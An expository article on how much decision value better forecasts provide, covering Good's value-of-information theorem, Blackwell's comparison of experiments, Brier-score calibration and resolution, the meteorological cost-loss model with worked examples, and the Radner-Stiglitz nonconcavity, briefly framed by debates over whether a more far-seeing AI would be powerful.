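# How Much Decision Value Better Prediction Gives an Advanced AI Agent

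## Predictive skill and decision value

Predictive skill is how much more accurate a forecaster is than a stated baseline, such as the base rate (how often an event happens overall) or a market price. Decision value is how much better an agent can expect to do by acting on the forecast instead of the baseline. Philosophers, statisticians and meteorologists have studied how the two are related since the 1920s, and the question now matters for arguments about AI risk. Some people argue that an AI system that foresees more than its human rivals would be very powerful because it would get its way against them. Others argue that AI will be safe because no system can plan far ahead in a chaotic world. Neither group explains how skill translates into decision value, even though a large gain in skill can add no value and a small gain can add a great deal.

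An office worker who keeps a folding umbrella in a bag all year would still carry it if the rain forecast went from useless to perfect. A photographer, however, has to decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. The photographer example comes from a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, which Torsell (2024) brought back to notice in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Hosiasson gave no figures, so suppose that the trip earns 20 if the day is dry and loses 30 if it rains, that staying at home earns 0, and that half of all Sundays are wet. With only the base rate, the trip has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, so the photographer never travels. With a perfect forecast, the photographer travels on every dry Sunday and earns an average of 10 a week, all of it due to the forecast.

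Meteorologists have long distinguished predictive skill from decision value. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) separated consistency (forecasters report what they believe), quality (the forecast matches what happens) and value (somebody gains by using it). The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality and little value. A forecast can also have low measured quality and high value. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, yet a human forecaster writing the public bulletin may find its forecast very useful.

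### From a forecast to an action

A forecast here is a probability *p* that some event will happen. The payoff of each of the agent's possible actions depends on whether the event happens. An agent that trusts the forecast calculates each action's expected payoff under *p* and takes the action with the highest. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) sets up weather decisions the same way, with costs to minimise instead of payoffs to maximise.

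If *p* is the chance of rain, the photographer's trip has an expected payoff of 20(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 20 − 50*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below 0.4, so 0.4 is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best action changes. (When the choice is whether to pay for protection against a loss, the threshold is the cost-loss ratio, the cost of protection divided by the loss.) A forecast helps the photographer only if it moves *p* across 0.4. A change from 45% to 35% makes the trip worth taking, while the larger change from 50% to 90% makes no difference because the photographer would stay home either way. Raeth and Ludwig show more generally that calibration is essential where the loss curves of two actions cross, and unnecessary over outcomes where one action always has the lower loss.

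The right baseline is whatever the agent would have acted on without the forecast. A private forecaster may look skilled compared with the base rate and still add nothing for a client who already reads the free national forecast.

### Scoring a forecaster

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

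$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecaster who always reports the true probability, given what there is to know, gets the best expected score.

Two different virtues go into this number. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the days given a 30% chance of rain, 30% turn out wet. Resolution is how far the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show the difference with weather that simply alternates, rain one day and none the next. Here are three forecasters facing that weather:

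| Forecaster | Chance of rain announced on wet days | Chance of rain announced on dry days | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Timid | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. The Brier score equals the calibration error plus the variance of the weather (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), minus the resolution. Predictive skill is the fraction by which a forecaster lowers the baseline's Brier score, 1 − *B*/*B*<sub>baseline</sub>. It is 1 for the perfect forecaster, 0 for the one who always states the base rate, and 0.75 for the timid one.

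The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated even though it knows nothing about the weather on any particular day. More generally, Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised procedure with no knowledge of weather can produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes from this that calibration alone cannot distinguish an expert from an uninformed procedure.

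Poor calibration is also easier to correct than poor resolution. Anyone with the timid forecaster's record can see that it has always rained after a forecast of "75%" and can adjust for that. Foster and Hart prove that this correction works in real time and for any sequence of weather. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by the calibration error. No similar correction exists for missing resolution, because a forecast of 50% every day doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Correcting calibration requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which an agent doesn't have for a kind of event that has never happened before.

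A better score does not always raise the photographer's income. The timid forecaster is worth as much as the perfect one, 10 a week, because 25% and 75% fall on the correct sides of the 40% threshold. An even more timid forecaster, who says 55% before wet days and 45% before dry ones, has a Brier score of 0.2025, which is a skill of 19% over the base rate. But these forecasts are worth nothing to a photographer who takes them at face value, because 45% is still too high to travel on.

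### The value of information

The value of information is the expected payoff of choosing with the forecast minus the expected payoff of choosing without it. If the forecast can deliver messages *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and *u*(*a*) is the payoff of action *a*, then

$$\text{Value} = \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid e_k]\;-\;\max_a E[u(a)]$$

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all Sundays and 80% on the rest. When the forecast is 20%, the trip has an expected payoff of 20 − 50 × 0.2 = 10. When it is 80%, the photographer stays at home and gets 0. The average payoff is 5 a week, compared with 0 without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 5 a week.

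Decision analysts find an upper bound on a forecast's value by imagining a forecaster who is never wrong, whom the lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307* call a clairvoyant. With a clairvoyant's forecasts, the agent takes the best action in every state of the world. The gain over the baseline is the value of perfect information, which is 10 a week for the photographer. The 20%/80% forecaster, with a skill of 0.36, provides half of that gain, so its relative economic value is 0.5.

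This ceiling depends on the decision and the base rate, not on the forecaster's skill. In a place where only 5% of Sundays are wet, the photographer would travel every week without a forecast and average 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 30 = 17.5. A perfect forecast would raise that to 19, so no forecaster of Sunday's rain, human or machine, can be worth more than 1.5 a week to the photographer. For the office worker with the umbrella, the ceiling is zero.

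Payoffs here are amounts that the agent wants to maximise on average. If the agent dislikes risk, the value of information can be defined in two ways, as the expected gain in utility or as the most the agent should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists these as separate measures and advises against using the gain in utility to compare information across decisions when risk attitude matters.

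### Why free information cannot hurt a lone agent

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note proving that an agent who can make a free observation before choosing expects to do at least as well by observing first as by choosing immediately. Torsell traces versions of the argument to Hosiasson, Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics, and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Skyrms dates Ramsey's note to the 1920s in *The Value of Knowledge*.

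The proof is short. Whatever message arrives, the agent can still take the action that looked best beforehand. The best action given the message is therefore at least as good, under the updated probabilities, as the old favourite. Average this over all the messages, weighted by how likely each one is, and the informed choice comes out at least level. In symbols, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the contribution of action *j* under message *k* to the expected payoff. Then

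$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The agent picks an action for each message on the left side, and a single action for all messages on the right. The two sides are equal when the same action is best under every message, as it is for the office worker. The messages "cannot hurt" only in expectation, by the agent's own probabilities. A photographer who travels on a 20% chance of rain will still get soaked one time in five.

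Good's result compares some information with none. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) addresses the harder problem of comparing two sources of information. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that every Bayesian decision-maker weakly prefers one source to another, whatever the decision, exactly when the second source is a garbled copy of the first, meaning that adding random noise to the first would reproduce the second.

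Many pairs of forecasters do not stand in that relation, and then their ranking depends on the user. Suppose one forecaster can identify a quarter of all Sundays as certainly dry and gives a two-thirds chance of rain on the rest. A second identifies a quarter as certainly wet and gives a one-third chance of rain on the rest. Both are calibrated and have a Brier score of 1/6. To the photographer, the first is worth 5 a week and the second 2.5. To a colleague who earns 30 on a dry trip and loses 20 on a wet one, the first is worth 2.5 and the second 5. No single accuracy score can rank these two forecasters correctly for both users.

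The guarantee that free information cannot hurt holds only under conditions that are easy to break. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as it stands. The information must take no time or money to get, and observing must not disturb the thing observed or the options available afterwards. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check.

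The agent must also update its beliefs correctly, choose the best action given those beliefs, and expect to do both. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer 2023) gives an example of incorrect updating, with payoffs of 20 and −30 like the photographer's. Suppose a forecast sends one of two messages. After the first, rain is certain. After the second, the chance of a dry day is 9/16 (about 56%), just short of the 60% that the trip requires. An agent that updates correctly stays home after either message and loses nothing. An agent that overreacts to the second message believes the chance is 5/8 (62.5%), travels, and loses about 1.9 per trip on average, so it would do better with no forecast. For any agent that overreacts, this average loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the decision.

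Underreaction is a milder problem than overreaction. An agent whose beliefs move only part of the way from the prior towards the belief the evidence supports never does worse with some information than with none, but it can do worse with more information than with less. In Whitmeyer's example, the agent moves half way. A coarse signal that leaves the chance of a dry day at either 0 or 3/4 earns this agent 5 on average. A finer signal, which splits the 3/4 into 5/8 and 7/8, earns it about 4.6, because the agent wrongly stays at home when the chance is 5/8. An agent that follows rigid rules can have the same problem. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) notes that Blackwell's guarantee relies on the agent choosing its action afresh at every new belief. Calculations of forecast value usually assume a user who updates beliefs and chooses actions perfectly, so *What is the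 true value of forecasts?* treats them as a best case, not as a measure of what actual users gain.

Good's proof also depends on a particular theory of rational choice. It fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box and leave a second one that visibly holds a thousand. An evidential decision theorist offered a free look inside the closed box will presumably refuse, because anyone who looks will then take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible decision theories for such agents.

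Finally, nobody else must change what they do because the agent is better informed. The photographer's forecast does not affect the rain. But card players who learn that an opponent has seen their hands will stop betting, so the opponent might have won more without looking.

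## How the cost-loss model prices a forecast

Meteorologists often study the choice between paying for protection and risking a loss. A highway authority, for example, can salt the roads tonight, or save the money and risk accidents on ice. The cost-loss model describes this choice using the cost *C* of protection and the loss *L* that an unprotected user suffers if the event happens. Together with the base rate and the forecaster's record of errors, they determine what the forecast is worth.

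Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the cost-loss model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on the effectiveness of weather warnings. J. C. Thompson wrote about the model in 1952, and again with Glenn Brier in 1955, in two papers that Glahn (2004) calls landmarks. Murphy used it in 1977 to compare the value of base rates, yes/no forecasts and probabilities. Richardson, who worked at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), then developed relative economic value in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, a 1998 memorandum that became a journal article in 2000. The measure is still used, for instance in *GenCast* (2023), which applies it to a machine-learning weather model.

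### The expense of each policy

On any one occasion, the user's expense is one of these amounts:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| User protects | *C* | *C* |
| User does not protect | *L* | 0 |

Let *r* be the base rate. A user who always protects pays *C* every time. A user who never protects loses *L* on a fraction *r* of occasions, for an average of *rL*. Without a forecast, the user can only pick the cheaper of these two policies and stick to it, so the baseline average expense is min(*C*, *rL*).

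A user with a perfect forecast protects only when the event is coming, and pays *rC* on average. This is the lowest average expense possible in the model. It is above zero because the user still has to pay for protection when the event is coming, such as salting a road before a frost. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, estimated that bad weather cost the United States $5.3 billion a year in losses that people could have prevented with adequate warning. By his calculation, errorless decisions would have saved only about 14% of that sum, partly because protection costs money.

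Real forecasters make two kinds of mistake, so the model needs two rates to describe a yes/no forecast. The hit rate *H* is the fraction of events that the forecaster predicted. The false alarm rate *F* is the fraction of non-events for which the forecaster wrongly predicted an event. A user who protects after every "yes" pays *C* for each hit and each false alarm, and *L* for each miss. The average expense is

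$$E_{\text{forecast}} = C\,[Hr + F(1-r)] + L\,(1-H)\,r$$

### When to act on a probability

If the forecast is a probability *p*, the user can pay *C* for certain or face an expected loss of *pL*. Protection is cheaper when *pL* > *C*, so the user should act when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The decision threshold is therefore the cost-loss ratio. Only this ratio matters, so a farmer who can spend $20 to avoid losing $100 should act at the same 20% probability as an airline that can spend $20,000 to avoid losing $100,000. The base rate does not appear in the rule because a good probability forecast already reflects it.

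The rule assumes that the forecasts are calibrated. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) shows that if they are not, the user should compare *C*/*L* with the corrected probability.

### Relative economic value

Relative economic value is the saving that the forecast brings, divided by the saving that a perfect forecast would bring:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

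Substituting the expenses above, dividing through by *L* and writing α for *C*/*L* gives

$$V = \frac{\min(\alpha, r) - \alpha\,[Hr + F(1-r)] - (1-H)\,r}{\min(\alpha, r) - \alpha r}$$

Suppose an event has a base rate of 0.2 and causes a loss of 100, and a forecaster has *H* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1. In 100 occasions the event happens 20 times. The forecaster predicts 16 of these events, misses 4, and raises 8 false alarms on the other 80 occasions. A user who follows the forecast protects 24 times and suffers 4 losses. Here are the average expenses per occasion for four users who pay different amounts for protection:

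| Cost of protection | Always protect | Never protect | Follow the forecast | Perfect forecast | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 4.96 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 8.80 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 18.40 | 12 | 0.20 |
| 70 | 70 | 20 | 20.80 | 14 | −0.13 |

All four users get the same forecasts. Protection is so cheap for the user who pays 4 that it makes sense to protect every time. Following the forecasts instead would mean taking four avoidable losses. Only two in three "yes" forecasts are right, so the expected loss after a "yes" is 67, and the user who pays 70 would spend more on protection than it saves on average.

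The negative values apply only to users who always follow the forecast. Anyone who knows the forecaster's record can get a value of 0 by ignoring the forecast, as ECMWF advises when the value is negative. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) applies the same comparison to epidemic models, where a negative score means that a decision-maker would have done better using the historical frequency of the event.

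### Where the value peaks

The formula is easier to read if it is split at the base rate. Users with α above *r* would never protect without a forecast, and for them it simplifies to

$$V = H - F\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

These users gain from hits and lose from false alarms, and false alarms hurt more as protection gets more expensive. Users with α below *r* would always protect without a forecast. For them,

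$$V = (1-F) - (1-H)\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

They gain when the forecast spares them an unnecessary expense and lose when it misses an event, and misses hurt more as protection gets cheaper. As α rises, the first expression falls and the second rises, so the value peaks where the two meet, at α = *r*. There, both equal *H* − *F*, which is 0.7 in the example.

Richardson explains the peak in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*. When the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so the base rate doesn't help the user choose between them. When protection is very cheap or very expensive, one of these fixed policies is already close to ideal and hard to beat. A perfect forecast also saves the most money at α = *r*, where it saves *r*(1 − *r*)*L*, or 16 in the example.

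The forecast has positive value only for users whose cost-loss ratio lies between how often the event follows a "no" forecast and how often it follows a "yes". Setting *V* to zero gives these limits. In the example, they are 5% (4 of 76 "no" forecasts) and 67% (16 of 24 "yes" forecasts). As with the photographer, the forecast helps only if it can move the probability across the user's threshold.

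Real forecasts can have value over a much narrower range of cost-loss ratios. Richardson evaluated single ECMWF forecasts, issued five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. The forecasts covered the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 could get up to about 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while users above 0.6 or below 0.2 got no value. These limits imply that rain followed roughly a fifth of the "dry" forecasts and three-fifths of the "wet" ones.

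The range of cost-loss ratios for which forecasts are useful also depends on the event. In early 1998, Richardson looked at six-day forecasts of unusual temperatures over Europe. Forecasts of departures of at least 4°C from normal helped users with ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. For users with ratios below 0.1, only forecasts of larger and rarer departures had any value.

### Why probabilities serve more users

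A forecaster who says only "yes" or "no" has to choose how likely the event must be before saying "yes", which sets a single threshold for every user. If the forecaster publishes the probability instead, each user can apply their own threshold.

Suppose the forecaster in the example privately distinguishes four kinds of occasion and says "yes" whenever the chance is 50% or more:

| Chance of the event | Occasions in 100 | Events | Yes/no forecast |
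|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| 50% | 14 | 7 | Yes |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | No |
| 0% | 36 | 0 | No |

The forecaster knows no more about the weather than before, and under the 50% rule these probabilities produce the same 16 hits, 4 misses and 8 false alarms. But a user who pays 4 for protection can now protect at 10% and do nothing at 0%, which lowers their average expense to 2.56 and raises the relative economic value from −0.30 to 0.45. The user who pays 70 can protect only at 90%, which raises the value from −0.13 to 0.33. The user who pays 20 gains nothing, because the 50% rule already led to the right action at every probability.

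Thompson's 1972 report contains the counts needed to check this on 915 real forecasts of precipitation at Seattle, made 36 hours ahead. Precipitation occurred on 309 of those occasions. The relative economic values below are calculated from those counts. One column is for users who protect when the forecast probability is above 50%, and the other is for users who protect when it reaches their own cost-loss ratio.

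| Cost-loss ratio | Value of following the yes/no forecast | Value of using the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.44 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | −0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | −1.34 | −0.06 |

At a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, using probabilities made a harmful forecast useful. At 0.7, it made a nearly worthless forecast modestly useful. Probabilities didn't help much at 0.4, where the yes/no rule was already close to right. At 0.1 and 0.9, even the probabilities were slightly worse than the base rate, which can happen when forecasts are imperfectly calibrated.

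Thompson estimated that the United States could gain $322 million a year from better use of existing forecasts, mainly through information about their uncertainty, and $417 million from more accurate ones. The first figure probably overstates the value of probabilities, because Thompson's baseline is a user who follows the yes/no forecast however badly it suits them. In Seattle, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 could have achieved the whole improvement by taking protective action every day, without using the forecast.

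Weather centres get their probabilities from ensembles. They run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count the share of runs in which the event happens. For the five-day rain forecasts, Richardson found that the ensemble was worth more than the single forecast to every user and had value over a much wider range of cost-loss ratios. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* illustrates the same result with seven-day temperature forecasts from the winter of 2021–22. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, report a similar gap for a machine-learning system, whose one-day yes/no forecasts had value at ratios of about 0.06 to 0.56 and whose ensemble had value at about 0.01 to 0.89. Keith and Mason, in *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, conclude that the traditional yes/no format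 for airport forecasts wastes considerable potential value.

Users still have to pick the right threshold. In the 1998 European temperature forecasts, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 got 40% of the value of a perfect forecast by acting when the forecast probability reached 10%, but would have got none of it by waiting until the probability passed 50%.

Published value curves for ensembles also tend to overstate their value. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions* that analysts usually try many thresholds on past data and report the value from the best one for each cost-loss ratio. A user acting in advance can't do that, so the curve shows the most the forecast could have been worth. Richardson's ensemble curves for rain use this method, but the Seattle table instead uses each user's own cost-loss ratio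 as the threshold.

### Measured cost-loss ratios

Few researchers have measured the cost-loss ratios of actual users. Richardson collects four cases from studies published between 1962 and 2001:

| Decision | Cost-loss ratio |
|---|---|
| Drying raisins | 0.03 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 |
| Loading fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 |

Someone with a ratio of 0.03 should protect even when the forecast probability is only 3%, although the protection will then be unnecessary 97 times in 100. A long run of false alarms is therefore not evidence that they are deciding badly. All four users' ratios are also below 0.2, where the single five-day rain forecast had no value. If these users are typical, a yes/no forecast with a 50% threshold is poorly suited to most people who need protection.

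Four cases are too few to establish that, although Richardson notes that general economic considerations also point towards low ratios. Thompson suggested that people's cost-loss ratios may cluster around the base rate of the weather that threatens them, because people adapt their activities to the local climate, especially in farming. That would put many users near the peak of the value curve, but Thompson had no data to test the idea. The two suggestions agree when the damaging weather is rare, because the base rate is then low too.

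For example, heavy rain of more than 20 mm in a day had a base rate of 0.02 in Richardson's data. Five-day ensemble forecasts of it reached a peak value of about 0.6 for users with low cost-loss ratios, but their Brier skill score was only 0.06. The skill score was low because the Brier score in effect averages value over users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and most of those users have no use for a forecast of such a rare event.

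Users with low ratios also benefit most from larger ensembles. An ensemble of ten runs cannot produce a probability between 0 and 10%, so it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk. In an idealised calculation, Richardson found that going from 10 to 50 runs helped users in general, while further runs mainly helped those with low ratios. For an event with a base rate of 1% and users concentrated at low ratios, adding runs continued to help up to several hundred. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that machine-learning models still have difficulty providing value at ratios below 0.01 for several types of event.

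### What the model assumes

The basic model assumes that the user has two possible actions, that protection works completely, that only the average expense matters, and that the user knows *C* and *L*. Real decisions often break at least one of these assumptions, and the consequences depend on which ones they break.

The basic cost-loss model allows only two actions, to protect or not, but many users can choose how much protection to buy. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) treats each level of a tiered warning as a separate cost-loss decision, with its own costs and losses but the same cost-loss ratio. If protection can vary continuously, the threshold rule determines how much to buy. Suppose each centimetre of flood barrier costs *C*, and each centimetre of water above the barrier causes a loss of *L*. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that the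 best height is the one the water has a probability of *C*/*L* of exceeding. If *C*/*L* is 0.1, the user should build to the height that the water has a 10% chance of exceeding.

Some decisions also come in stages. In *The economic value of snowstorm forecasts in winter road-maintenance decisions*, Liljas describes a model in which central authorities first decide whether to wake the crews, and local authorities then decide whether to salt before the snow arrives. A forecast that comes in time for the second decision may be too late for the first.

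The two-action simplification seems to matter more for some decisions and forecast ranges than for others. Thompson tried five categories of weather for airport operations, with forecasts 3 to 7 hours ahead, and for a Los Angeles construction project, with forecasts 24 hours ahead. The potential gains from better forecasting were only a little smaller than with two actions. Laugesen and colleagues studied river-flow forecasts up to 30 days ahead in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin. They found that, for users with expensive protection, the two-action model was misleading about the value of forecasts more than a week ahead.

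If protection prevents only part of the loss, the relevant ratio is the cost divided by the preventable part. For the user who pays 20 to protect against a loss of 100, preventing only half the loss raises the threshold from 20% to 40%. With the yes/no forecaster from the example, the relative economic value falls from 0.70 to 0.53, and the saving per occasion falls from 11.2 to 3.2. The saving falls much more sharply than the relative value because even a perfect forecast is now worth less.

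Richardson gives a formula for the threshold in any choice between two actions when an event may or may not happen. The threshold is what the precaution costs if the event doesn't happen, divided by the sum of that cost and what the precaution saves if the event does happen. For the photographer, the precaution is staying at home, which forgoes 20 on a dry day and saves 30 on a wet one, so the threshold is 20/(20 + 30), or 0.4, as before. The formula for relative economic value still holds, with this threshold in place of *C*/*L*.

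**Risk neutrality.** A user who fears a large loss will pay for protection at a lower probability than *C*/*L*. Economists often model this fear by assuming that people value wealth by its logarithm, so that losing half of it is equally bad at any level of wealth. With *C* = 20 and *L* = 100, such a user should act at about 15% instead of 20% if they own 200, and at about 8% if they own 110, since the loss would nearly ruin them.

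Thompson modelled caution differently by having users act on the lower end of a confidence range around each forecast. For precipitation 36 hours ahead, a cautious user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 would protect at a forecast of 32%. Laugesen and colleagues found that forecasts are typically worth more to risk-averse users, though how much more depends on the decision and the size of the possible damage.

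Users often don't know their own costs and losses precisely. An error makes them act at the wrong threshold, which does harm only if a forecast falls between that threshold and the correct one. In the four-level example, a user with a true cost of 20 who believes it is 45 still acts correctly every time, because no forecast lies between 20% and 45%. If the same user believes the cost is 5, they will also protect when the forecast is 10%, and the relative economic value drops from 0.70 to 0.45.

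The model also treats every occasion as separate. It assumes that one loss does not make the next one worse, and that users follow a rule just as faithfully after ten false alarms as after none. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* instead lets losses compound and trust fall after repeated false alarms in cities exposed to natural hazards. The estimated value of the forecasts depended heavily on the assumptions about compounding. Falling trust is especially risky for users with low cost-loss ratios, because the correct threshold gives them the most false alarms.

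## How decision value changes as accuracy improves

The cost-loss model gives the value of one forecaster at one level of skill. Deciding whether to pay for a better forecaster also requires knowing how much value the improvement would add. Depending on how a forecast error turns into a loss, the first improvements may add nothing, or the last ones may add almost nothing.

### What a forecast error costs

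Suppose a user can pay 30 to protect against a loss of 100, so the decision threshold is 30%. The true probability of the event is 35%, meaning the best estimate anyone could make with the information available. If the forecast is 25%, the user does not protect and faces an expected loss of 35 instead of paying 30. The difference of 5 is the user's regret, which is the expected loss from the action taken minus the expected loss from the best action given the true probability.

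A forecast of 31% would also have been wrong, but the user would have protected and had no regret. A forecast of 35% when the true chance is 90% is off by 55 points and costs nothing either. If *p* is the true probability, *q* the forecast and *t* the threshold, and the possible loss is 1, then

$$\text{Regret} = \begin{cases} |p-t| & \text{if } t \text{ lies between } p \text{ and } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

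*Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) starts from this formula. The formula does not directly include the size of the error, *q* − *p*, but a larger error makes the threshold more likely to fall between the predicted and true probabilities, and allows the true probability to be further from the threshold. Regret can never exceed the size of the error.

A score based on a single threshold therefore cannot distinguish two forecasts on the same side of that threshold, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out.

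### Why a little skill can be worth nothing

Suppose the event has a base rate of 10%. With a threshold of 30%, the user never protects without a forecast. Now the user gets a signal that says "yes" or "no" and is right with probability *a*, whether or not the event is coming. At *a* = 0.5 the signal is a coin toss, and at *a* = 1 it is perfect. After a "yes", the chance of the event is

$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)}$$

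Here is what happens as the signal improves. The Brier skill is that of a forecaster who converts each signal into the correct probability.

| Probability that the signal is right | Chance of the event after a "yes" | Brier skill | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 21% | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 31% | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
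| 0.95 | 68% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The signal has no value until *a* reaches about 0.794, which is more than half the distance from a coin toss to perfect accuracy. Below that point, even a "yes" leaves the chance below 30%, so the user does the same thing every time. Above it, the cost-loss formula gives a value of *a* − (27/7)(1 − *a*), as a fraction of the value of a perfect forecast. This value rises linearly, by nearly 5% of the value of a perfect forecast for each extra percentage point of accuracy.

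At *a* = 0.9, the signal is right exactly as often as always predicting "no". It still has half the value of a perfect forecast because it makes different mistakes. In 100 occasions, it produces nine false alarms and misses one event, while always predicting "no" misses all ten.

The flat stretch depends on the user as well as the signal. For a user whose threshold equals the base rate of 10%, the value is 2*a* − 1, which rises with every improvement in accuracy. At *a* = 0.75, this user gets half the value of a perfect forecast, while a user with a threshold of 30% gets nothing.

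Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends it. The theorem has two main conditions. First, the probability of each message must change smoothly as the amount of information increases from zero. Second, as the amount of information falls to zero, the agent's best action after every message must approach the action it would take with no information. Under these conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. So if more information has any value, that value must grow at an increasing rate over some range.

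With no information, the agent takes the same action after every message, so a slight change in how often each message arrives doesn't change its payoff. The agent can also adjust its action slightly after each message, but the old action was already the best one, and small moves away from a maximum barely change the payoff.

Chade and Schlee list some practical consequences. Nobody buys a small amount of information, and demand can jump from zero to a large amount as the price falls. People also tend to specialise in producing information.

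The conditions fail when an agent is exactly undecided, like the user with a threshold of 10%, because any hint is then enough to decide the choice. They also fail when information arrives as a rare but conclusive message. Suppose that on a random 11% of occasions a forecaster tells the user with a 30% threshold exactly what will happen, and otherwise says nothing. This forecaster has a Brier skill of 0.11, the same as the noisy signal at *a* = 0.75. The noisy signal was worthless, but the conclusive messages have a relative economic value of 0.11. At a skill of 0.39, the noisy signal is more valuable, at 0.51 compared with 0.39 for the conclusive messages.

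*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) works out how much a small piece of information is worth to different agents. In its main example, somebody decides whether to insure a possession and for how much. The policy has a fixed fee, so buying no insurance is best if the chance of loss is below about 33%. Above that, the best amount of cover rises smoothly with the chance of loss. The person then learns that the chance of loss is higher or lower than they thought by a small amount ε, with equal odds.

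If the person was well below the threshold, the news has no value. If they were exactly at the threshold, its value is proportional to ε. If they were already buying insurance, its value is proportional to ε², because they adjust the cover only a little from an amount that was already nearly right. News half as large is then worth a quarter as much.

De Lara and Gossner also compare two ways of learning over a short time. Watching a noisy gauge changes beliefs in small steps, so it is worth nothing at first to a person far from the threshold. Waiting for a rare alarm can be worth something to the same person immediately if the alarm would change their action.

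So the theorem does not show that weak information is always worthless. Chade and Schlee call their conditions strong, though they think it is hard to rule out increasing returns in any fairly general model. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* shows that, whatever the agent's preferences, the first small amount of information has no marginal value if the average movement in beliefs becomes negligible compared with the amount of information as that amount goes to zero.

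### Why the last errors cost little

For one user on one occasion, regret stays the same as the forecast improves until the forecast crosses the user's threshold, and then it drops to zero. Total regret declines smoothly when many users with different thresholds rely on the same forecast.

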